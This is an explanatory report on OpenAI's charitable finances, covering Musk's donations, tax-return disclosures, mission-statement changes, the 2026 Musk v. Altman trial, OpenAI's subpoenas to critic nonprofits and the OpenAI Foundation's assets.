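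From the beginning, Altman considered putting wealthy technologists in charge of OpenAI. In a June 2015 email to Musk, he proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The email became an exhibit at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Under the plan, a foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world" (The Verge, 2026). Of the five, only Altman and Musk joined the board.

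In May 2023 Mark Harris, a reporter for the technology news site TechCrunch, pieced together part of OpenAI's donor list from other organisations' tax returns. The most important intermediary was YC.org, a charity linked to Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman led in 2017. The Musk Foundation's published list of grants included $10 million to YC.org, which gave money to OpenAI. Cause IQ's *Program areas at OpenAI*, a page in a commercial database of nonprofits, shows a grant of $16,028,500 from YC.org to OpenAI for 2017, almost half of everything OpenAI received that year.

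A reader who looked only for direct grants from the Musk Foundation to OpenAI would have missed this $10 million. The amounts on the two returns also differ. If YC.org's grant included all of Musk's $10 million, someone else supplied the other $6 million, and YC.org's list of grants does not show who.

Timing also makes the tax returns harder to interpret. In its *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ* for 2018, OpenAI explained that a donor had pledged $20 million in 2017 but paid it in 2018. OpenAI's financial statements counted the gift in 2017, while its tax return counted it in 2018. The gift made up 40 per cent of the donations on the 2018 return, and OpenAI did not name the donor.

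### How much Musk gave

At least six figures for Musk's contribution have circulated:

| Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $100 million | Musk's posts on Twitter, March 2023 |
| About $50 million | Musk in a CNBC interview, May 2023 |
| No more than $57.4 million | TechCrunch's upper limit, May 2023 |
| About $15 million | Gifts that TechCrunch could trace to him, May 2023 |
| Less than $45 million | OpenAI's blog post, March 2024 |
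| About $38 million | The court record in Musk's lawsuit |

Musk first said he had given OpenAI $100 million, but its tax returns show that this is wrong, even without donor names. *Elon Musk fumes over OpenAI becoming ‘$30B market cap for-profit’* (Mollman, 2023) reported that he asked in March 2023 how a nonprofit to which he had given $100 million had become a for-profit company worth $30 billion. A week later he wrote that he had donated "the first $100 million". But OpenAI had received only $47.0 million from all donors by the end of 2017 and $96.9 million by the end of 2018. Musk could have given the first $100 million only if he had been OpenAI's sole donor for its first three years, including ten months after he left the board.

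In May he told CNBC that he wasn't sure of the exact number but that it was around $50 million. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, compared both statements with TechCrunch's finding that only about $15 million was traceable to him. That figure includes the $10 million that went through YC.org. It is a minimum because it leaves out any gifts he made in his own name or through a donor-advised fund.

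*Elon Musk Archive* (Lopatto and Kastrenakes, 2023), a page of short news items from The Verge, includes TechCrunch's upper limit. An outsider can calculate such a limit by taking all donations to OpenAI and subtracting those that must have come from someone else. If donations totaled $133.2 million, a limit of $57.4 million means that at least $75.8 million came from other donors.

The $38 million in the court record falls between the two TechCrunch figures, so the public-records method worked, although it left a range of more than $42 million for Musk's possible donations. The court figure also agrees with OpenAI's 2024 statement that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, since subtracting $38 million from the $133.2 million total leaves $95.2 million. On these numbers, Musk supplied about 29 per cent of the donations through 2021, which is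 a large share for one person but much less than the 75 per cent his original claim implied.

The amount came up again when Musk testified in federal court in Oakland in April 2026. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed him on how much he had actually contributed, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Musk complained that Savitt had designed his questions "to trick me". The lawsuit was meant to settle the separate question of what Musk's gifts entitled him to.

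### The names that Schedule B withheld

The trial also reportedly brought out the names of other early donors. They show which kinds of giver a search of public records can find:

| Donor | Who or what it is | Where the public could find a gift |
|---|---|---|
| Aphorism Foundation | Reid Hoffman's private foundation | Its own Form 990-PF |
| Good Ventures | The foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Its own Form 990-PF |
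| Fidelity Charitable | A sponsor of donor-advised funds | Its list of grants, without the account holder's name |
| Gabe Newell | Head of the video game company Valve | No public list, if he gave directly |
| Amazon Web Services | Amazon's cloud-computing business | No public list |
| Alameda Research | The trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who also founded the FTX exchange | No public list |

A patient researcher could have found the two foundations years before the trial by searching funders' own tax returns. The trial also named Fidelity Charitable, but only as an intermediary, and its return already showed that. Such a search could not have identified Newell or the two companies.

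OpenAI voluntarily disclosed some of its donors. It named Amazon Web Services as a backer at its launch. In a February 2018 post, it welcomed Newell and several other new donors and announced that Musk would leave the board but continue to donate. Such announcements omit the amounts, which the public version of Schedule B lists without donors' names. Of the donors, Alameda would have been the hardest to identify without a court case.

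OpenAI's 2024 return also gives a clue to where the later gifts came from. OpenAI's total support for 2020 to 2024 was $8.87 million, and at most 2 per cent of that, about $177,000, could count as public support from any one ordinary donor. OpenAI reported that no donor had exceeded this cap, although it received $5.0 million in 2023 alone. If OpenAI filled in the form correctly, that money came either from at least 29 unrelated donors or, more simply, through publicly supported charities, to which the cap does not apply. A grant from a donor-advised fund would fit the second explanation, in which case OpenAI's confidential Schedule B for 2023 probably named the fund's sponsor.

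### The nonprofit after 2019

Until 2018 the returns gave outsiders a good view of OpenAI, because the charity employed the researchers and paid for the research. The 2016 return shows that Ilya Sutskever, the research director, earned $1.9 million. In 2018 OpenAI spent $51.5 million, and its best-paid staff included Dario Amodei, who earned $384,167 and later co-founded Anthropic.

In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, and moved most of its work there. The charity contributed assets to the new company and kept control of it. The charity's spending fell by 94 per cent in a year. It reported eleven employees for 2020, two for 2023 and one for 2024. The only pay it reported for 2024 was $12,933, to an officer who was both treasurer and secretary. A related company paid Altman $65,638.

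A business does not have to publish a Form 990, so most of OpenAI's finances stopped being public just as they became much larger. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists thirteen related companies, including subsidiaries in Dublin and Singapore, but gives no income or assets for any of them. The charity reported total assets of $14.7 million, nearly all in cash, and no investments. In October 2024, investors valued the business at $157 billion, the figure in the headline of ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*.

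In a note at the end of the return, OpenAI explained the charity's stake. Investors and employees could receive profits up to a cap, and the charity was entitled to everything above it. The charity also had a "small investment interest" in exchange for the assets it had contributed. It received no income from either in 2024. The return showed a modest grantmaker with a complicated list of affiliates, and the balance sheet gave no separate value for the charity's rights. A year later, after the recapitalisation had turned those rights into shares and rights to more shares, they were worth about $167 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

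The descriptions of the charity's work add to the confusion because they include the work of the business. For 2024 OpenAI reported $7.7 million of programme spending, and under the same heading it described the video model Sora, the free release of its o1-mini model and a partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The $7.7 million plainly did not pay for all this. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 mentions more than $15 million of support for nonprofits and researchers, but reports only $2.6 million in grants. The larger figure included free access to OpenAI's models, and the return does not break it down. The charity had a reason to mention these achievements, since they came "through its control" of the business, as OpenAI put it, but including them makes it hard to tell what the charity did with its own money.

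The list of grants is much clearer. In 2024 the charity gave away $7,610,333, nearly three times as much as the year before and about 21 times as much as in 2022:

| Purpose | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| "Superalignment" research | $4,927,000 | Twelve universities and institutes and the research group EleutherAI |
| AI Safety Fund | $1,000,000 | Meridian Prime |
| Research on AI safety | $333,333 | Center for AI Safety |
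| Economic opportunity, education, farming and other causes | $1,350,000 | Six organisations, including Khan Academy and Operation HOPE |

"Superalignment" was OpenAI's name for the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley received the largest grants for it, $950,000 each. The first three rows make up 82 per cent of the total, so AI safety was the charity's main cause. The charity paid for the grants almost entirely from savings, since it received only $4,433 in donations that year. The grants were useful to academic laboratories but tiny compared with the budget of the business that the charity controlled.

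### The mission statement

Every Form 990 asks for a brief description of the organisation's mission. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared OpenAI's answers in all nine returns:

| Return | Wording |
|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | OpenAI aims to advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of "humanity as a whole", free of any need for financial return. It wants to help the world build safe AI, spread the benefits widely and share its plans openly. |
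| 2018, 2019 | The passage about working in a larger community and sharing plans openly is gone. |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity". |
| 2021 | The mission is now to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence". OpenAI will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself, where earlier it wanted to help the world do so. |
| 2022, 2023 | The AI is to be one that "safely benefits humanity". |
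| 2024 | One sentence remains: the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". |

Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the last change while reviewing the 2024 return. The change drew wide attention because it removed the word "safely". That word had appeared only in the 2022 and 2023 returns, though Fortune (2026) incorrectly reported that it had been in every earlier one. The returns before 2022 all mentioned "safe AI technology", so the 2024 statement is the first with no reference to safety.

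It is also the first without the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been there since 2016 and had stayed through four years of commercial expansion. This may be the more important loss for a charity that controls a business, because a regulator or donor could have measured the company's conduct against that phrase.

Altman signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025, less than three weeks after the recapitalisation, and the form already used the charity's new name, the OpenAI Foundation. The new wording therefore reflects the organisation as it was in late 2025 more than its work in 2024. It also closely follows the mission in OpenAI's public charter of 2018, so OpenAI may have been bringing its tax return into line with language it already used.

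Willison argues that the statement has legal weight because the IRS can use it to judge whether a charity is keeping to its purpose. However, the certificate of incorporation sets the purpose that binds the directors, and a charity cannot amend it by rewording a tax form. Elsewhere in the same return, OpenAI still wrote of developing "safe, effective, and productive" AI and described the board committee it had formed to oversee safety. The deletion of "safely" is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had stopped caring about safety, but better evidence of what it was willing to promise. Over eight years, OpenAI removed openness, independence from profit and finally safety from the statement, and of these only "safely" had been added late.

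### The promise to share documents

Organisations that file Form 990 also report whether they make their governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest policy public. Sharing these documents is voluntary, except for any included in the application for tax exemption. According to Siviq, a site that republishes data from nonprofit returns, OpenAI's answer for 2016 was "Documents available upon request". It gave the same answer for years afterwards.

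In December 2023 the magazine Wired asked OpenAI for the documents. The previous month, OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days, and most of the directors had left. The current bylaws would have shown who could appoint and remove directors, and the conflict-of-interest policy would have helped outsiders judge how the board was supposed to handle its leaders' other investments. OpenAI refused, telling Wired that its policy had changed, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public*, a summary of Wired's January 2024 report.

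Contxto's *OpenAI Reverses Transparency Pledge, Denies Access to Key Documents* (2024) reported that a spokesperson, Niko Felix, said the change dated from 2022 and brought OpenAI into line with the common practice of not distributing internal documents. This explains little about the timing, since other organisations were equally reticent in 2016, when OpenAI chose to promise more. The difference by 2022 was that OpenAI controlled a business with a large outside investor, Microsoft. Its 2024 return stated, "No documents available to the public except as required by law."

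Two other nonprofits linked to Altman also told the IRS that the public could see their documents on request, then withheld information from Wired. They were OpenResearch, which studies the effects of giving people regular cash payments, and UBI Charitable. LeadingAge Ohio, which republished Wired's follow-up report, says it is unclear whether anyone had asked for the documents in earlier years. The IRS does not penalise charities for changing this kind of disclosure policy.

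The documents that OpenAI had to disclose were more dependable. Its early bylaws became public because it filed them with California's charity registry in August 2017, along with its *CT-1 Registration Form* (2017). Its 2016 application for tax exemption contained much more specific commitments than the mission statement. ABC News reported in 2024 that OpenAI had told the IRS it had no plans for joint ventures with for-profit companies and did not plan "to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". It intended to make its research freely available to everyone. When asked about this in 2024, a spokesperson said OpenAI now believed it could best carry out its mission by developing products that help people solve problems, many of them free, and that commercial partnerships had helped.

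## Elon Musk's lawsuit over his gifts to OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million without a written gift agreement. He sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024 because he had decided that the charity had become a business, and he later added Microsoft as a defendant. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in the spring of 2026 and ended without settling whether a donor can enforce an informal understanding with a charity. However, the judge had already ruled in Musk's favour on part of that question, and the founders' emails and private notes had shown how much a large donor can get from a charity while still giving.

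### Musk's influence while he was paying

In 2015 Altman asked Musk for $30 million over five years. Musk texted back that they had to discuss governance, because he didn't want to fund something that went "in what turns out to be the wrong direction". Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes these messages, which Musk's lawyers later presented as the conditions of his gifts.

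Musk gave OpenAI $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent from September 2016 to September 2020, according to the January 2026 ruling in the case, published by FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Without the rent, his total is about $25 million, or five quarterly payments. He also gave four Teslas as bonuses for employees he had chosen.

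Paying in instalments gave Musk leverage he would have lost by giving the $25 million at once. By 2017 the founders believed that building artificial general intelligence would cost more than donors would give. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever leaned towards a for-profit affiliate, while Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow". On 20 September, during an argument over who would run the organisation, he told the others by email that they could either start something themselves or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would not fund it "until you have made a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he was providing "free funding for you to create a startup".

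Altman replied the next day that he was still "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent a similar assurance through Shivon Zilis, an OpenAI board member who worked for Musk. In November Brockman and Sutskever showed Musk plans for raising more donations.

Musk may have made the threat after his funding had already stopped. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its request for a ruling without a trial that Musk had ended his significant funding in August 2017, a month before the email. Musk testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled" and then stopped the quarterly payments. OpenAI's total donations still rose by half in 2018.

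Brockman's private notes, which Musk obtained through the lawsuit, show how unreliable the assurances were. In November 2017 Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a "b-corp" (a for-profit company with a public purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" by converting it without Musk. Brockman was still arguing with himself, and OpenAI stayed a nonprofit for the time being, so the notes are not a confession to a finished plan. But Musk had no way to know that the people who made him promises in response to his threat doubted that they would keep them.

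The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports OpenAI's argument that in 2017 Musk himself pushed for a for-profit company, on condition that he control it, and that he left the board when the others refused. The trial evidence included a dispute over whether he would have "unilateral control" of such a company. Brockman's notes also support OpenAI's account. He wrote in September 2017 that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

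Both accounts can be true. Musk may have most wanted a company that he controlled, but still preferred a nonprofit to a company that the others controlled. His influence came from co-chairing the board as well as from being one of OpenAI's largest donors.

Musk resigned from the board in February 2018 and agreed to "continue to donate and advise". Over the next two and a half years he paid just under $10 million of OpenAI's rent, or less than $4 million a year, a small fraction of what OpenAI spent in 2018. Altman sent him draft terms for the new for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement the following March, but Musk didn't reply to either. By then he had no vote, and OpenAI could easily have replaced his remaining payments.

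### What a charitable trust is

A completed gift belongs to the charity. A donor who dislikes how the charity uses it can stop giving, but needs a legal claim to do more. The obvious claim is breach of contract, and Musk's case began with an alleged founding agreement. The court dismissed his express contract claim, and he dropped his implied contract claim in October 2025. Of his original 26 claims, four against OpenAI remained for trial: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment and two kinds of fraud.

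Under California law, a person (the "settlor") creates a charitable trust by handing over property for a charitable purpose and intending the recipient to be bound by that purpose. The law requires evidence of that intention but doesn't require a signed document, which is why the theory suited Musk.

Musk said his money came with two promises: that OpenAI would stay open source, meaning that it would publish its technology for anyone to use, and that it would stay a nonprofit. The dispute was over whether the money did come with these promises, and whether he was entitled to enforce them. Nobody disputed that OpenAI, like every charity, has to use its assets for its charitable purposes.

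Traditionally, enforcement was the attorney general's job, partly because a charity that any past donor could sue might spend its money on lawyers. Musk had also applied to become a "relator", a private person who sues with the attorney general's permission, but was turned down.

### The January 2026 ruling on donor standing

On 15 January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's request for summary judgment, which ends a claim before trial if no reasonable jury could accept it. At that stage she had to read the evidence in Musk's favour, so she did not find that his gifts had created a trust. But she held that he could sue to enforce a trust if they had created one.

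Gonzalez Rogers's reasoning starts with *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a 1964 decision of the California Supreme Court. Before *Holt*, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The court extended that right to trustees and others with a "sufficient special interest", partly because leaving enforcement to one public official did not work well. Justice Roger Traynor added that donors who direct their gifts to particular charitable purposes have an interest in the trust. That remark does not bind later judges because the court did not need it to decide the case. The court also warned against lawsuits that harass charities, but Gonzalez Rogers took this to be mainly about suits by the general public.

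She then turned to *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, a 2005 case in which a donor had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. If UCLA did not meet the donor's conditions, the money was to go to another medical school. UCLA took the gift but did not appoint anyone qualified. When the donor sued, UCLA argued that only the attorney general could do so. A California appeals court let the case go ahead.

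The last part of the judge's reasoning concerned the Restatement (Third) of Trusts. Restatements are summaries of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers. They are not statutes, but courts often follow them. Under the second version, from 1959, creating a charitable trust did not by itself give the settlor the right to sue to enforce it. The third, from 2012, lists the settlor among those who can sue. *Holt* had relied on the second version, and California courts have since consulted the third as its update, so the judge concluded that California law now lets settlors sue.

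OpenAI read the same authorities differently. It pointed to a passage in *Holt* that limits objections to people with a "definite interest in the property", such as a trustee, a beneficiary or someone to whom the property would return. Musk had conceded that his gifts would never return to him. OpenAI also cited *Patton v. Sherwood*, a 2007 California appeals decision, for the rule that a settlor who keeps no such right cannot sue. It argued that the donor in *L.B. Research* could sue only because the contract took the money away from UCLA if UCLA broke the terms. The judge answered that the money would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor, so the donor in that case had no claim to the property either.

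That is a good answer on *L.B. Research*, but the case still differs from Musk's. The donor there had a written agreement that set detailed conditions and named a substitute recipient, while Musk had texts, emails and a shared understanding. According to OpenAI, no California court had adopted the third Restatement's rule on settlors. A federal judge is supposed to apply state law as it stands without predicting how it will change, but Gonzalez Rogers relied openly on a "modern trend". Other courts may agree with her about the trend, but a federal trial judge's reading of state law does not bind them.

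### Why giving through intermediaries did not end his rights

Musk's gifts reached OpenAI through intermediaries. He first gave to YC.org, which was OpenAI's fiscal sponsor at the time, and later recommended grants from donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. His agreements with all three included notice that he no longer controlled the money.

OpenAI argued that Musk had given up his legal interest in the money when he paid it to the intermediaries, and had received his tax benefits in exchange. It also argued that if the gifts had created any trust, its settlors were Vanguard, Fidelity and YC.org, since they owned the money when OpenAI received it. OpenAI added that no court had ever let someone who gave through a fund or a fiscal sponsor bring such a claim against the charity that received the money.

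Its main authority was *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund* (2022), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Philip Pinkert had sued the sponsor of his donor-advised fund over high fees, and the court held that the fees had not injured him in a way that gave him standing. Gonzalez Rogers found three differences:

- Pinkert sued the sponsor over its fees. Musk sued the charity that ended up with the money, for breaking the terms of the gift.
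- Pinkert had no right to advise on the money that went to fees. Musk had a right to recommend grants, and had used it to choose OpenAI.
- The trial court in *Pinkert* had itself set *L.B. Research* apart, because that donor had put a restriction on the gift and Pinkert had not.

She also noted that neither side could identify an instance in which YC.org or a fund had failed to pass on Musk's money when he asked. She wrote that if giving through an intermediary ended a donor's standing, many charitable trusts would lose a possible enforcer.

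The ruling is hard to reconcile with how tax law treats the same payments. The public support test treats a grant from a donor-advised fund as the sponsor's gift, but the ruling treated such grants as Musk's because he had chosen the recipient. A donor could therefore take an immediate deduction for giving up control and years later go to court over how the charity used the money. The judge was more realistic than tax law about who made the decision, but one step in her reasoning is weak. She wrote that Musk had kept a right to advise the charitable trust, citing his agreements with the intermediaries, but those agreements only let him recommend where a fund's money went and gave him no say over it once it reached OpenAI.

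### General gift or specific purpose

Even a donor with standing needs a trust to enforce. Under the Restatement, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is made for a specific purpose, such as money given to a hospital for medical research, but not if it is made for the charity's general purposes.

OpenAI argued that Musk's gifts were general because the restrictions he claimed were the same commitments it had made to everyone in its founding documents. If those were enough to restrict a gift, it argued, every donor to every charity could sue. OpenAI's tax returns and audited accounts reported no restricted gifts, and Musk, who had access to them, had not objected. The certificate of incorporation was also weaker than he suggested, since it committed OpenAI to open-sourcing technology only "when applicable".

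The judge replied that a gift's specific purpose can overlap with what the charity already does. For example, a gift for medical research can create a trust even if the recipient is a research hospital. She held that Musk could likewise have created a trust by giving on the condition that OpenAI remain open source and nonprofit, and left the question of whether he had set that condition for trial.

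OpenAI's argument seems stronger here than on standing. The gift in the hospital example rules out some uses of the money because the hospital also does other things. A condition that a nonprofit remain a nonprofit does not specify which of its activities the money must fund. Musk's best evidence that he meant something more was the September 2017 email, in which he made further funding depend on OpenAI's structure. But he had already made most of his gifts by then, and in the following years he paid only rent.

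### What Musk asked the court to do

In January 2026 Musk told the court that he wanted OpenAI's nonprofit to pay him more than $100 billion. This would have given him most of the wealth of the charity his suit was meant to protect. His expert multiplied the value of the business by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the part of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk's contributions. The result was at least 2,600 times what Musk had given.

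He changed course on 7 April, three weeks before the trial. Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff’s Amended Notice of Remedies*, renounced any personal benefit and asked for five orders:

1. OpenAI and its business would have to keep the founding commitments to safety, open research and broad public benefit, and the court would supervise future products and fundraising that affected them.
2. Altman would leave the nonprofit's board, and he and Brockman would lose their posts at the company.
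3. Both men would hand over to the charity the shares and other benefits they had gained from the business.
4. Others who had gained at the charity's expense, including Microsoft, would return those gains to it.
5. The court would undo the recapitalisation of October 2025.

Three days later, OpenAI (2026) replied and called this an ambush. It pointed out that claims on a charity's behalf belong to the charity, and that the judge had ruled in 2025 that Musk could not bring them. Under California law, only a director, a large enough group of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director, and Musk was none of these. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the recapitalisation for more than a year before they let it proceed, and Musk had not tried to block the final version. His expert on nonprofits had testified that his concern was with earlier restructurings.

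OpenAI objected partly to the timing, but its objection also exposed a problem for any donor who sues. If Musk won money for himself, he would be taking back a gift, at an enormous profit, from the charity he said others had robbed. Winning it for the charity would mean doing the attorney general's job without the attorney general's authority. The January ruling had let his case proceed without settling what remedies he could seek.

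### The trial and the time limit

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April. The Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* reports that the judge split it into a liability phase and, if needed, a remedies phase, and gave the jury only an advisory role. She would make the final decision on both.

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued in closing that Musk's gifts came without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce" (Michigan Public, 2026). The defence also cited the nonprofit's stake in the business, worth roughly $200 billion, as proof that nobody had looted it. Musk's side replied that Brockman had acquired a stake worth $30 billion and that the deals with Microsoft had stripped the nonprofit of meaningful resources.

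On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to choose between the two sides' accounts. He had three years to bring the charitable trust claim from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the breach. Since he sued in August 2024, the claim was late if he should have known before August 2021.

| Date | What Musk knew or was told |
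|---|---|
| 2017 | He suspected that he was being "swindled", by his own testimony |
| August 2018 | Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit subsidiary |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announced the subsidiary, and Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announced an investment of $1 billion |
| September 2020 | Musk posted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" and made his last rent payment |
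| **August 2021** | **The cut-off, three years before he sued** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion |

Musk argued that the change had been gradual and that he understood it only at the time of the $10 billion deal. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports that he also claimed the breach was not complete until that deal removed the caps on investors' profits. Some of the record supported him. Altman had told him in 2019 that investors "should never expect a profit", and no evidence showed that Altman had told him how high the cap was or that the nonprofit had transferred "substantially all" of its intellectual property.

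Still, the jury's answer is easy to understand. Musk wrote in 2020 that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, so he had reason to investigate. Public records would have helped him, since OpenAI's tax return for 2019 showed the collapse in the charity's spending. Such disclosure helps donors, but it can also start the limitation period for their claims, and a donor who waits until the harm is beyond doubt may be too late to sue.

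Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict, adopting it as the court's own (PBS, *Jury sides with OpenAI*), and dismissed the claims, including the one that Microsoft had aided the breach. She said she was prepared to do so "on the spot" because substantial evidence supported the finding. The verdict came during a hearing about remedies and made that hearing unnecessary.

### What the court never decided

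The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reproduces the verdict form, which shows that the jury answered only the questions about timing. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached one, or whether Altman and Brockman had unjustly enriched themselves. They also did not rule on OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival. Musk was therefore right that he had not lost on the merits, but no finding supports his statement that nobody who followed the case could doubt the theft of a charity.

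Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. His chances look poor, because the date by which someone should have discovered a wrong is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the judge made the same point. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, also thought that such a ruling could very rarely be appealed.

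The advisory jury adds some uncertainty. Shari Diamond, who studies juries at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that a jury helps make the outcome look legitimate, but an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's decision rather than the jury's verdict.

An appeal could also put the January ruling at risk. Federal courts may hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered an injury of his own, and an appeals court has to check this even if neither side raises it. The Ninth Circuit would then have to decide how far its decision in *Pinkert* reaches. Until a higher court settles that question, donors who give through funds can cite the January ruling but can't rely on it.

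Musk's antitrust claims, which do not concern his rights as a donor, were set aside for a possible second phase, along with OpenAI's counterclaims against him. In *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, Swift (2026) thought the trial testimony about fierce competition in AI would not make the antitrust claims easier to prove.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

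While Musk was trying to enforce his gifts to OpenAI, OpenAI was trying to find out whether he was paying its critics. Each side in an American lawsuit can send subpoenas, legally binding demands for documents or testimony, to people outside the case, usually without asking a judge first. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers sent them to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company or questioned its restructuring:

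- Encode, which campaigns for laws on AI safety
- The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies
- The Future of Life Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI and had received money from Musk in its early years
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- The Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity
- Ekō, which campaigns against corporate abuses
- The San Francisco Foundation, a community foundation that had organised other charities to ask California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets

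Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas on X in October 2025. He said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to block the restructuring, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk. The suspicion had some basis, since Musk was suing OpenAI while building a competitor. Evidence that he was secretly paying its critics would have supported OpenAI's claim that he was trying to harm it.

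But the subpoenas covered much more than evidence of payments from Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a demand for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then campaigning for a state AI safety bill. Calvin denied that Musk funded the group and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

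Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said he would have answered no if OpenAI had simply asked whether his group had taken Musk's money. Instead, he said, OpenAI asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public with whom his group had discussed the restructuring. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was also critical, writing publicly that the subpoenas did not seem great and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

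A narrower request would have been enough for the purpose Kwon gave. In *Bonta*, the Supreme Court treated subpoenas as a narrower alternative to collecting every charity's donor list. OpenAI, a private company, used subpoenas against its opponents. A recipient can ask a judge to narrow or cancel a subpoena, but that takes a lawyer, and the smaller groups had only a few employees.

Encode objected in writing and did not hand over the messages. Calvin said OpenAI never replied. In Law360's account of the trial, OpenAI attacked Musk's motives by pointing to his rival company and his failed bid for control. The account does not mention secret funding of nonprofits. The subpoenas caused harm even where OpenAI did not pursue them. Johnston said insurers later refused to sell the Midas Project liability insurance because of the dispute.

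## The OpenAI Foundation's tax status, wealth and grants

OpenAI's charity became the richest in the United States, at least on paper, while Musk and OpenAI fought over whether anyone had looted it. OpenAI Inc. renamed itself the OpenAI Foundation on 28 October 2025, the month a recapitalisation left it with about 26 per cent of the company. Its tax return for 2025, which became public in December 2026, valued its interests in OpenAI at about $167 billion. It gave away about $41 million in 2025. A private foundation with the same wealth would normally have to distribute billions of dollars a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity and has no minimum payout.

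### What the Foundation owned at the end of 2025

The OpenAI Foundation had only about $14 million available at the start of 2025, according to Νιάκα's *OpenAI Foundation* (2026). By 31 December it held $140.2 billion of equity in the business and $26.8 billion of rights to more shares, EconoTimes reported. Its 26 per cent stake does not include those rights. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) describes the rights as warrants, which let the holder acquire shares later on agreed terms, and reports that the total put the Foundation ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation in assets.

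The charity gained less in 2025 than the jump from $14 million to $167 billion suggests. It already had a claim on profits above the investors' cap, but its 2024 return did not include a value for that claim. In the recapitalisation, the charity exchanged the claim for shares, which are easier to price.

The $140.2 billion value on the Foundation's return for its 26 per cent stake is an estimate, and nobody has tried to sell a stake that large. It implies that the whole company is worth about $539 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) put the stake at roughly $130 billion in early December 2025. The difference between the two valuations of the stake is about 250 times what the Foundation gave away in the whole year.

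Very little of this wealth is cash. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange in 2025, so the Foundation could get cash from them only by selling to private buyers, borrowing against them or receiving dividends. Selling also means giving up part of any later growth. But Νιάκα reports that OpenAI raised money in 2026 at successively higher valuations. Investors therefore wanted the shares, and the Foundation could probably have sold a few billion dollars' worth.

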